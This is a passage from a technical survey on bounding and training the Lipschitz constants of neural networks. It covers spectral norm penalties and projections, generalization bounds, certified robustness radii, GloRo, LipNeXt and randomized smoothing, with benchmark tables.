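Yoshida and Miyato (2017) add a penalty on the squared norms to the training loss, which Luo and colleagues write as (λ/2)(‖W₁‖² + … + ‖Wₙ‖²). If G is the gradient of the original loss and η the learning rate, each update becomes

W ← W − η(G + λ‖W‖uvᵀ).

The extra term shrinks only the largest singular value, while ordinary weight decay shrinks them all.

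Miyato and colleagues (2018) divide each matrix by its norm, so the network uses W/‖W‖ in place of W. They designed this method for generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Discriminators are often unstable during training, and the division limits how sharply their output can change. If G is now the loss gradient for the divided matrix, the gradient for W is (G − g·uvᵀ)/‖W‖, where g is the sum of the entries of G times those of W/‖W‖. This gradient is perpendicular to W because scaling W no longer affects the network.

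Gouk and colleagues (2021) let each training step proceed as usual and then correct the result with

W ← W / max(1, ‖W‖/c).

This projection scales down any matrix whose norm exceeds c and leaves the others unchanged. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, applies it to networks that predict how a robot's surroundings will change. The planner repeatedly replaces these networks with linear approximations. The norm limits and smooth activations together bound the approximation error.

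The remaining option is to penalize the whole product K = ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖ by adding μK to the loss. This adds μ(K/‖Wₖ‖)uvᵀ to the gradient for layer k, so the layer with the smallest norm gets the largest added gradient.

| Method | What it controls | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on squared norms | sum of the squared layer norms | none |
| Division | each layer norm | exactly 1 per layer |
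| Projection | each layer norm | at most c per layer |
| Penalty on the product | the layer-norm product | none, unless training adjusts μ |

The guarantees for division and projection hold only if the program does not underestimate the norms, and power iteration can.

In a ReLU network with n layers, limiting each layer's norm to c permits the same functions as limiting the product of the norms to cⁿ, because we can scale one layer up and another down by the same factor, adjusting the biases to match, until all the norms are equal. The same rescaling connects the two penalties, since at a fixed product K the sum of squared norms reaches its minimum, nK^(2/n), when the norms are equal. For the example network, equalizing the norms lowers the sum from 7.236 to 6.472 without changing the function or the product. The methods can still behave differently in training, and for activations such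 as tanh, layer limits and a product limit permit different functions.

### The link to generalization

Yoshida and Miyato wanted to improve generalization, meaning performance on data the network has not seen. A theorem by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, summarize it as follows. With m training examples and inputs of length at most B, the gap between the error on new data and the error on the training data is at most of order

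B · K · (R₁^(2/3) + … + Rₙ^(2/3))^(3/2) / √m,

leaving out logarithmic factors. Rₖ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of Wₖ, divided by its spectral norm. Halving K while keeping the ratios Rₖ fixed halves the bound.

However, a small product isn't enough to make this bound useful. Each Rₖ is at least 1, so even with K = B = 1 the bound reaches 1, the highest possible error rate, at about 39 layers for 60,000 examples. For a 100 × 100 orthogonal matrix, which stretches every direction equally, R is 100, and three such layers give a bound above 2. Orthogonal matrices have the largest R of any square matrices of their size, so the layers that make the product an exact Lipschitz bound also make the other factor in this formula as large as possible.

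Golowich and colleagues also prove a lower bound on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the networks in a class can match random labels. For networks of width h with limits only on their spectral norms, this complexity can be as large as order B · K · √(h/m). Bounds of this type therefore generally need some dependence on products of norms, and limiting spectral norms alone cannot remove the dependence on width. The result concerns the whole class of permitted networks, so it does not show that a particular network with a large product will generalize badly.

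### What the limit rules out

The main objection is that limiting a loose bound restricts the network more than intended. If we divide both matrices of the example network by their norms, the product becomes 1, but the true constant falls to 2/3.236 = 0.62, so more than a third of the permitted sensitivity goes unused.

The problem is sometimes unavoidable. The absolute value function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope jumps by 2 at zero. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, a neuron with input weight a and output weight c changes the slope by |ac| when it switches, so the values of |ac| for the neurons that switch at zero must add up to at least 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their sum is at most the length of the input weight vector times the length of the output weight vector, which is the layer-norm product. The product is therefore at least 2, whatever the network's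 width and biases. If we limit the product to 1, the steepest multiple of |x| that the network can represent is ½|x|.

Depth can make this much worse. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, give the example of the tent function ½ − |x − ½| on inputs between 0 and 1. The usual ReLU network for it has product 2. The function's outputs lie between 0 and ½, and it leaves values in that range unchanged, so applying it again has no effect. Ten copies in a row therefore still have Lipschitz constant 1, but their product is 1,024.

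One remedy is to replace ReLU with MaxMin, an activation from Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) that sorts the neurons in pairs, putting the larger value first. Sorting only rearranges values, so a small change in MaxMin's input keeps its full length in the output, whereas ReLU deletes the part of the change carried by inactive neurons. For example, a two-layer MaxMin network can compute |x| using layers of norm 1. The first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2), MaxMin sorts this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the second layer, with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2, returns |x|. Younger uses a smoothed version of MaxMin for this reason.

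### Can training remove the looseness?

Kuang and colleagues reply that many sets of weights usually give the same function, and that training can find one for which the product is a tight bound. They prove this for the stack of square linear layers described earlier, which returns its input unchanged and so has a true Lipschitz constant of 1. In the proof below, n is the number of layers and K is the product of the layer norms.

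1. The norm of a matrix product is at most the product of the norms, so K is at least 1.
2. If every layer is the identity matrix, K equals 1. The smallest possible K is therefore the true constant, and minimizing K removes all the looseness.
3. The inverse of Wₖ is the product of all the other matrices in cyclic order, Wₖ₋₁…W₁Wₙ…Wₖ₊₁. Its norm is therefore at most the product of the other layers' norms.
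4. The condition number of Wₖ is ‖Wₖ‖ · ‖Wₖ⁻¹‖, so it is at most K. When K is 1, every layer has condition number 1.
5. Conversely, a matrix with condition number 1 is a positive number times an orthogonal matrix. If every layer has this form, the numbers are the layer norms, and they must multiply to 1 because the whole stack preserves length.

The first two steps extend to any square linear map A. K is at least ‖A‖, and it equals ‖A‖ when one layer is A and the rest are the identity.

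The result does not automatically carry over to ReLU networks. Between two linear layers, we can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse without changing the function. With a ReLU between the layers, this works in general only for matrices that reorder the neurons or rescale them by positive factors. As a result, the smallest possible product in the |x| example with one hidden layer is 2, still twice the true constant.

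The theorem also describes the minimum but doesn't show that training reaches it. A penalty can lower the product by making the function flatter without tightening the bound. Kuang and colleagues nevertheless propose as a general principle that the product becomes a tight bound when training penalizes it in networks with more parameters than they need. This is a hypothesis for nonlinear networks, though they cite GloRo, where a product bound tightened during training.

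### Replacing ReLU with cosines and sines

Kuang and colleagues chose an activation that removes some causes of looseness in the bound. It turns each number x into the pair (cos x, sin x). The slopes are −sin x and cos x, whose squares always add up to 1, so the activation preserves the length of a small change at every input and no neuron can be dead.

The pair also makes biases unnecessary inside the network, because

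w sin(x + b) = (w sin b) cos x + (w cos b) sin x.

In the earlier sine example, neurons with biases half a period apart cancelled each other without lowering the product. If we combine two such neurons into one cosine and one sine, both weights are 0, so the cancellation lowers the norm. Each neuron also has a trainable scale r and outputs r cos(x/r) and r sin(x/r). Changing r changes the neuron's frequency but not the bound.

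This design does not guarantee a tight bound. Two identical neurons with output weights of 1 and −1 compute cos x − cos x = 0, but the product of the layer norms is 2. The penalty has to discourage such arrangements.

Training minimizes the loss plus μK. Every 200 steps, the program updates the multiplier by

μ ← μ · K/L,

where L is the target for the product. If K is twice the target, μ doubles, and if K is half the target, μ halves.

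Kuang and colleagues trained classifiers with 100 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST, using ten targets from 10 to 100. They compared their method with convex potential layers, SDP-based Lipschitz layers, almost-orthogonal layers (which rescale the columns of each matrix so that the matrix's norm is at most 1) and Sandwich layers, which build LipSDP's condition into the weights. As an ablation, they trained ordinary ReLU networks with the same product penalty. The table gives the training loss in millionths for five of the targets.

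| Target L | Sandwich | Convex potential | ReLU with product penalty | Cosine-sine with product penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 440 | 305 | 3,300 | 548 |
| 16.7 | 41.7 | 31.6 | 322 | 36.6 |
| 21.5 | 9.85 | 12.5 | 83.9 | 8.97 |
| 46.4 | 0.802 | 3.60 | 0.928 | 0.207 |
| 100 | 0.0209 | 0.293 | 0.0152 | 0.0084 |

The cosine-sine network had the lowest loss at the seven loosest targets, and convex potential layers had the lowest at the other three. In the ablation, the cosine-sine activation helped at every target, but by very different amounts. The ReLU network's loss was 6 times that of the cosine-sine network at a target of 10, 12 times at 27.8 and 1.8 times at 100. At the three loosest targets, the ReLU network also had a lower loss than Sandwich, so a plain product penalty can compete with a semidefinite method when the limit is loose. The two networks in the ablation are not perfectly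 matched, because the cosine-sine network has about 12% more parameters.

These differences hardly affected test accuracy, which was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every target, even though the permitted bound varied tenfold. MNIST is a small and easy dataset. For the two penalty methods, the reported loss averages only the training steps at which the product was within its target. One cosine-sine network exceeded its target by 0.23% at the end of training.

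The second experiment used autoencoders, which compress an image to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Kuang and colleagues limited the Lipschitz constant to 1 and compared the results with principal component analysis (PCA), the best linear method. The table gives the mean squared error per pixel on the training images, in thousandths.

| Numbers kept | PCA | MaxMin | ReLU with product penalty | Cosine-sine with product penalty |
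|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.87 | 37.87 | 37.87 | 33.37 |
| 16 | 27.29 | 27.29 | 28.29 | 22.66 |
| 32 | 17.24 | 17.24 | 19.09 | 13.28 |
| 64 | 9.29 | 9.28 | 10.61 | 7.03 |
| 128 | 4.29 | 4.27 | 6.02 | 3.38 |

The cosine-sine network's error was 12% to 24% below PCA's, while no other method improved on PCA by more than about 0.5%. The product penalty alone cannot explain this, because the ReLU network with the same penalty did worse than PCA at four of the five sizes.

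The comparison with PCA is inexact because each neural network has a constant of at most 1 in a norm it learned during training, whereas PCA has a constant of 1 in Euclidean length. Kuang and colleagues did not limit how much the learned norm can distort distances, so the networks could be far more sensitive than PCA in Euclidean length.

The experiment also doesn't show that the bound became tight. For the cosine-sine autoencoders, the products were between 0.97 and 0.99, but a search for the most sensitive pairs of inputs found ratios of only 0.52 to 0.76. The search may have missed more sensitive pairs, or the product may be nearly twice the true constant.

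### What a network with a limited product can approximate

Shi and colleagues (not the group behind the bound-propagation method) ask whether a ReLU network can become arbitrarily accurate while its product stays below a fixed limit. They first tighten the product, using the fact that two neurons with exactly opposite weights and biases can't both be on. For each layer, they remove rows and columns so that no such pair remains, and take the largest norm over all the ways of doing this. Multiplying these norms gives the split spectral norm product, which is 1 for the tent function and also for ten tents in a row.

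Shi and colleagues start with x², because a network that can square numbers can also multiply them and so build polynomials. The standard method adds up sawtooth functions whose slopes double at each level, so its norm product grows exponentially. Their construction divides the sawtooth at level i by 2ⁱ, so each has a slope of at most 1. With D hidden layers, the error is at most 2⁻ᴰ, and the split product stays below 2.34 at any depth. The true Lipschitz constant of x² on inputs between 0 and 1 is 2, so this bound is at most 17% too high.

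The main theorem covers functions of d inputs between 0 and 1 that have smoothness s, which roughly means s bounded derivatives. It requires s to be greater than d/2 + 1. For every D, some ReLU network with about D log D layers approximates the function with an error of at most order

D^(−s/d).

The network's width and split product stay below limits that do not depend on D. With two inputs and s = 3, for example, quadrupling D divides the error bound by eight. According to Shi and colleagues, earlier bounds for deep networks under a fixed norm limit did not improve with depth.

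The smoothness condition is strict when there are many inputs. For a function of 784 pixels, s must exceed 393. The limit on the product is fixed but enormous. With two inputs, the formula for just one part of the network gives a limit with more than a trillion digits, although the construction may need far less.

Shi and colleagues then fit networks to n noisy measurements, with a penalty on the split product. They prove that the expected squared error shrinks like n^(−2s/(2s+d)), apart from logarithmic factors, while the expected product stays bounded. No method can achieve a faster rate for every function of this smoothness. If an attacker can move each input by up to η, the error bound grows by a fixed multiple of η². The proof assumes that the noise doesn't have heavy tails and that the depth and penalty strength are chosen using s. It also assumes that training finds the exact minimum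 of the penalized loss, which is not guaranteed in practice.

In simulations with 500 data points and one or two inputs, the penalty lowered the steepest measured slope in all 24 settings, by 31% to 75%. The penalty in these tests was probably the ordinary product, because training almost never produces two neurons with exactly opposite weights and biases. The penalized networks were more accurate in all 12 settings with two inputs, but usually slightly less accurate with one.

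Some of the fitted functions were flatter than the true one, consistent with the objection to product limits, but this did not always hurt accuracy. One true function of two inputs had a maximum slope of 3.58. At the highest noise level, the networks trained with the penalty had an average maximum slope of only 2.36, but their mean squared error was 0.0091, compared with 0.0124 for those trained without it. The unpenalized networks had an average maximum slope of 6.58, probably because they fit some of the noise.

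## When does the product certify a prediction as robust?

A classifier scores each class and predicts the one with the highest score. The layer-norm product limits how fast the scores can change, so the prediction cannot change until the input has moved far enough for another score to match the highest one. For an ordinary network this guaranteed distance is usually too small to be useful, but training can make it much larger.

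### The certified radius

Let m be the gap between the two highest scores at some input, and let L be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores.

1. If the input moves by a distance r, the vector of scores moves by at most Lr.
2. Suppose a competitor's score changes by a and the winner's by b. Then a² + b² is at most (Lr)², and the competitor gains a − b on the winner.
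3. The gain is largest when the two scores move equally far in opposite directions, by Lr/√2 each. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2·Lr.
4. The prediction cannot change as long as r is below m/(√2L), which is the certified radius.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proved this for the Euclidean norm in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018). Brau and colleagues generalize the result, replacing the factor √2 with 1 for the ℓ₁ norm and 2 for the ℓ∞ norm.

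With a gap of 3 and a bound of 10, the certified radius is 3/14.14 = 0.212. The radius falls to 0.00011 with a bound of 19,248, which is the product for Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, one step is about 36 times larger than this radius, so the certificate would cover no image except the original. If the true constant were 17.1, the steepest slope on their grid, the radius could be 0.124.

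The example network becomes a two-class classifier if we treat ReLU(2x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂) as the scores. At (1, −1), the scores are 2 and 0. The last layer is now the identity, so L is 2.288 and the certified radius is 2/(√2 × 2.288) = 0.618. The nearest input at which the scores tie is (0, −1), at distance 1. The true Lipschitz constant of the difference between the scores is 2, which would give a certified radius of 1.

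A large gap doesn't guarantee robustness without a bound on the Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-10 in which an ordinary ResNet-56 has a gap of 10.2 at an image, but the gap vanishes within a distance of about 0.07. At the same image, a network with Lipschitz constant 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.34.

A certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, so a certified prediction can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the percentage of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius.

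### The pairwise certificate

The general certificate allows for the two scores moving in opposite directions at full speed. We can do better by bounding their difference directly. Let w₁ and w₂ be the rows of the last weight matrix Wₙ that produce the two scores. The difference between the scores is itself the output of a network, whose last layer is the single row w₁ − w₂, so its Lipschitz constant is at most

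‖w₁ − w₂‖ · ‖Wₙ₋₁‖ · … · ‖W₁‖.

This is never larger than √2 times the full product, because w₁ − w₂ is the transpose of Wₙ times a vector with entries 1, −1 and zeros, which has length √2. It can be much smaller when the two rows are similar. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (3, −1) has norm 4.243, and √2 times that norm is 6, but the difference between the rows is (0, 2), which has length 2. With this last layer, the certified radius in the case above rises from 0.212 to 0.636.

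Each competitor now has its own bound. The certified radius is the smallest ratio of gap to bound over all competitors, and the competitor with the smallest ratio is not always the runner-up. Tobler and colleagues use this form in their verified certifier.

### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues build the certificate into the training loss. The user picks a radius c, and the program adds √2cL to every score except that of the correct class before computing the usual loss. The network gets a low loss only if the correct class's score exceeds every other score by enough to certify the radius c. Training can achieve this by widening the gap or lowering L. If c is too large, the loss is lowest when the network gives the same output for every input.

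During training, the program estimates each norm with one round of power iteration per step, which adds about as much computation as one more example in the batch. A certificate requires a true upper bound, which the program computes once after training.

On a small image classifier, the method raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. The new radius exceeds 0.97, the median distance at which an attack had fooled the ordinary network. Most of the gain came from a tighter bound. The product was 39.9 times the steepest gradient Tsuzuku and colleagues could find in the ordinary network, and 1.42 times the steepest they could find after training. Their search may underestimate the true constant, so both ratios may overstate how loose the bound is.

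The results were weaker for a 16-layer residual network trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The median certified radius was 0.029, although the network became harder to attack. Its accuracy against changes of length 0.5 was 55.1%, compared with 21.0% for a network trained with ordinary weight decay and 20.4% for one trained with a penalty on only the spectral norms of the weights. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.3% to 96.4%. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute the spectral norm penalty's poor result partly to batch normalization, which can scale the values back up after a penalty has shrunk the weights. Their method includes the normalization layers in L.

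### GloRo

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an extra class that means "not certified". Suppose class j has the highest score yⱼ, and let Kᵢⱼ be the pairwise bound for competitor i. The score of the extra class is

the largest value of yᵢ + εKᵢⱼ over all competitors i.

The extra class's score is the highest that any competitor could reach, relative to the winning class j, after an input change of length ε. If class j still has the highest score, the prediction is certified at radius ε. For scores of 5 and 2 and a pairwise bound of 14.14, the extra class scores 3.41 at ε = 0.1, so the prediction is certified. At ε = 0.3 it scores 6.24, which is above 5, so the prediction is not certified.

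The simplest way to train such a network is to apply the usual cross-entropy loss to all the classes, including the extra one, which is never the correct answer. Leino and colleagues got better results with a loss in two parts,

cross-entropy of the original network + λ · (divergence between the original probabilities and those with the extra class).

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the extra class has probability p, it shrinks all the other probabilities by the same factor, 1 − p, and the divergence works out as −ln(1 − p). In the example it is 0.18 at ε = 0.1 and 1.46 at ε = 0.3. The weight λ sets how much accuracy the training may give up for robustness. (The paper prints the two distributions in the opposite order, which would make the divergence infinite, because the original network gives the extra class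 a probability of zero.)

Lipschitz-margin training raises the scores of all the wrong classes, including those with no chance of being predicted. GloRo's extra score depends only on the class closest to overtaking the predicted one. The following table gives certified accuracy in percent for GloRo and three other methods from 2018 to 2020. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

| Dataset and radius | GloRo, unaltered images | GloRo, certified | Local Lipschitz bounds | Convex relaxation | Randomized smoothing |
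|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.0 | 95.7 | 84.7 | 94.0 | 97.4 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 97.0 | 62.8 | 47.9 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 77.0 | 58.4 | 51.3 | 50.9 | 64.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 36/255 | 35.5 | 22.4 | 20.1 | out of memory | 16.9 |

GloRo beat the method with local bounds on every dataset, even though a local constant is never larger than the global one. Leino and colleagues prove that a global constant can be enough in principle. If local constants certify a finite set of points at radius ε, any two of these points with different predictions must be more than 2ε apart. They then build a new classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest point in the set, and use the distance to the boundary between labels as its score. This score has a global constant of 1, and every point in the set is more than ε from the boundary, so the global constant certifies them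 all. The proof does not show that training can find such a function, or that the layer-norm product would be tight for it.

They also measured how tight the product was after training, by searching for the steepest slopes.

| Dataset | Layer-norm product | Lower estimate of the global constant | Estimate as a share of the product | Average local estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, radius 1.58 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 83% | 0.8 |
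| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 70% | 3.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 47% | 0.8 |

Replacing the product with the lower estimate would raise certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58% to 64%. The resulting certificates would not be valid, but the exact global constant is at least as large as the lower estimate, so using it would add at most six percentage points for this network. These measurements rely on power iteration, and the published certifier had the flaws described earlier.

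### Networks with a product of 1

Another approach is to build every layer with norm at most 1, so that the product is at most 1 at any depth. Scaling the bound down to 1 does not by itself change the certified radius, because dividing the last layer by L divides both the gap and the bound by L. The radius then depends on how large a gap the network can produce under the limit.

The bound can be very loose even when every layer has norm 1. Suppose the layers alternate between halving the first coordinate of a two-dimensional vector and halving the second. Each layer has norm 1, but every two consecutive layers halve the whole vector. After ten layers the true constant is 1/32 while the product of the norms is still 1, so the certified radii are 32 times smaller than the true constant would allow. Gradients shrink by the same factor during backpropagation, which also makes the network harder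 to train.

An orthogonal matrix avoids this problem because it preserves the length of every vector. The matrix must have at least as many rows as columns. Luo and colleagues point out that a matrix with fewer rows than columns sends some directions to zero, even if its rows are perpendicular with length 1 and its norm is therefore 1. The activation must preserve length too, so MaxMin, which sorts its inputs in pairs, is suitable and ReLU is not.

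In a network of square orthogonal layers with MaxMin, followed by a last layer whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1, the gradient of every gap has length exactly √2 wherever it exists, so the bound on the gap's Lipschitz constant is exact. The certified radius can still be too small, because the gradient may change direction. For example, a gap of 1 + |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at x = 0. Its certified radius there is 1, although the gap never reaches zero at any x.

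Brau and colleagues sort the ways of keeping matrices orthogonal by where the constraint acts:

- A penalty in the loss pulls each matrix towards orthogonality. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on the penalty replaces each singular value σ with σ(3 − σ²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. In practice the classification loss pulls the matrices away again, so their norms are only close to 1.
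- A formula turns free parameters into an orthogonal matrix. If A equals minus its own transpose, for instance, the matrix exponential of A is orthogonal. In two dimensions, A = [[0, −a], [a, 0]] gives a rotation by the angle a. The program has to evaluate the formula and its gradient at every training step.
- The optimizer moves only along the set of orthogonal matrices, by multiplying the current matrix by a small rotation at each step.

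Some residual designs, including the convex potential layers described earlier, keep the constant at 1 without orthogonal matrices. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) notes that such layers still tend to become nearly orthogonal during training.

For a network with L = 1, one common training loss subtracts √2ε from the correct class's score and divides all scores by a temperature before applying softmax. According to Brau and colleagues, higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but lower accuracy on unaltered images. A later loss called EMMA adapts the offset for each example to the class closest to winning.

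### How LipNeXt works

Hu and colleagues' network, LipNeXt, uses the third approach. Because each training step is small, the program can approximate the matrix exponential with the first few terms of its series, which takes only a few matrix multiplications. The approximation errors build up, so once per epoch the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

The network has no ordinary convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves the length of every image only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. (This requires a kernel that is small compared with the image.) Such a convolution just shifts the image, possibly flipping its sign. Each LipNeXt block therefore does the following:

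1. It adds a learned number to each pixel position, so that later steps can tell positions apart.
2. It mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel in each direction, and reverses the mixing.
3. It applies a second orthogonal matrix and a bias, then takes the absolute value of some of the channels.

Taking absolute values preserves the length of small changes, and it can do everything MaxMin can. A network can sort a and b by rotating them into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, taking the absolute value of the second, and rotating back.

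### Certified accuracy in 2026

The standard CIFAR-10 radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. A change of length 36/255 could move one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values in the image by about 0.65 of a step each. The table gives accuracies in percent and includes rows from before 2026 as history. BRONet, by Lai and colleagues (2025), builds its orthogonal convolutions from reflections.

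| Network | Year | Parameters | Generated images in training | Unaltered images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | 2021 | not given | no | 77.0 | 58.4 | | |
| Almost-orthogonal layers | 2022 | 136 million | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
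| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Extra training images improved certified accuracy more than network design did. Adding images from a diffusion model raised the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt by 6 points at the smallest radius and 11.6 at the largest. It led BRONet, trained with the same kind of data, by less than one point at each radius. Without generated images, the larger LipNeXt did worse than the smaller one at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. The gains from more data may be hard to sustain, because each doubling of the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, according to a measurement cited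 by Brau and colleagues.

ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of larger photographs, is much harder. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius, so the accuracies in the LipNeXt row come from different models.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Unaltered, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Unaltered, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023) | 51 million | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
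| BRONet (2025) | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | | |
| BRONet (2025) | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | | |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At radius 1, the larger LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 8.2 points higher than LiResNet's. At radius 36/255, it leads the BRONet trained with generated images by only half a point, despite having about 23 times as many parameters. More parameters still help. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times wider raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Going from 64 to 128 layers at a fixed width brought no gain.

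These were the highest scores in the comparison by Hu and colleagues in January 2026. They were calculated on the assumption that every layer has norm 1, and Brau and colleagues caution that whether this holds depends on the low-precision arithmetic LipNeXt uses in training. Brau and colleagues also know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Local verification and randomized smoothing

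Local verification analyses a network around one input at a time. For a network not trained to have a small product, it can prove much more than the product can. Given enough time, a complete verifier finds either a proof or a counterexample. The drawback is the computation needed for every new input, as with the local bounds described earlier. In tests by Leino and colleagues, certifying the CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds with GloRo, 5.8 seconds with local Lipschitz bounds, and 42 minutes with the convex relaxation.

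Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. It works with any base classifier, including large models with no useful Lipschitz bound, and it beat GloRo on two of the four benchmarks above. Its certificate is also a gap divided by a Lipschitz constant. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two most likely classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂ under noise, the certified radius is

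(σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this is 0.64. However, the program can only estimate the probabilities by sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, typically set at about 0.1%. It may need up to 100,000 samples per input, and certifying the CIFAR-10 test set took more than ten hours. The guarantee also applies to the majority vote, not to the original network.
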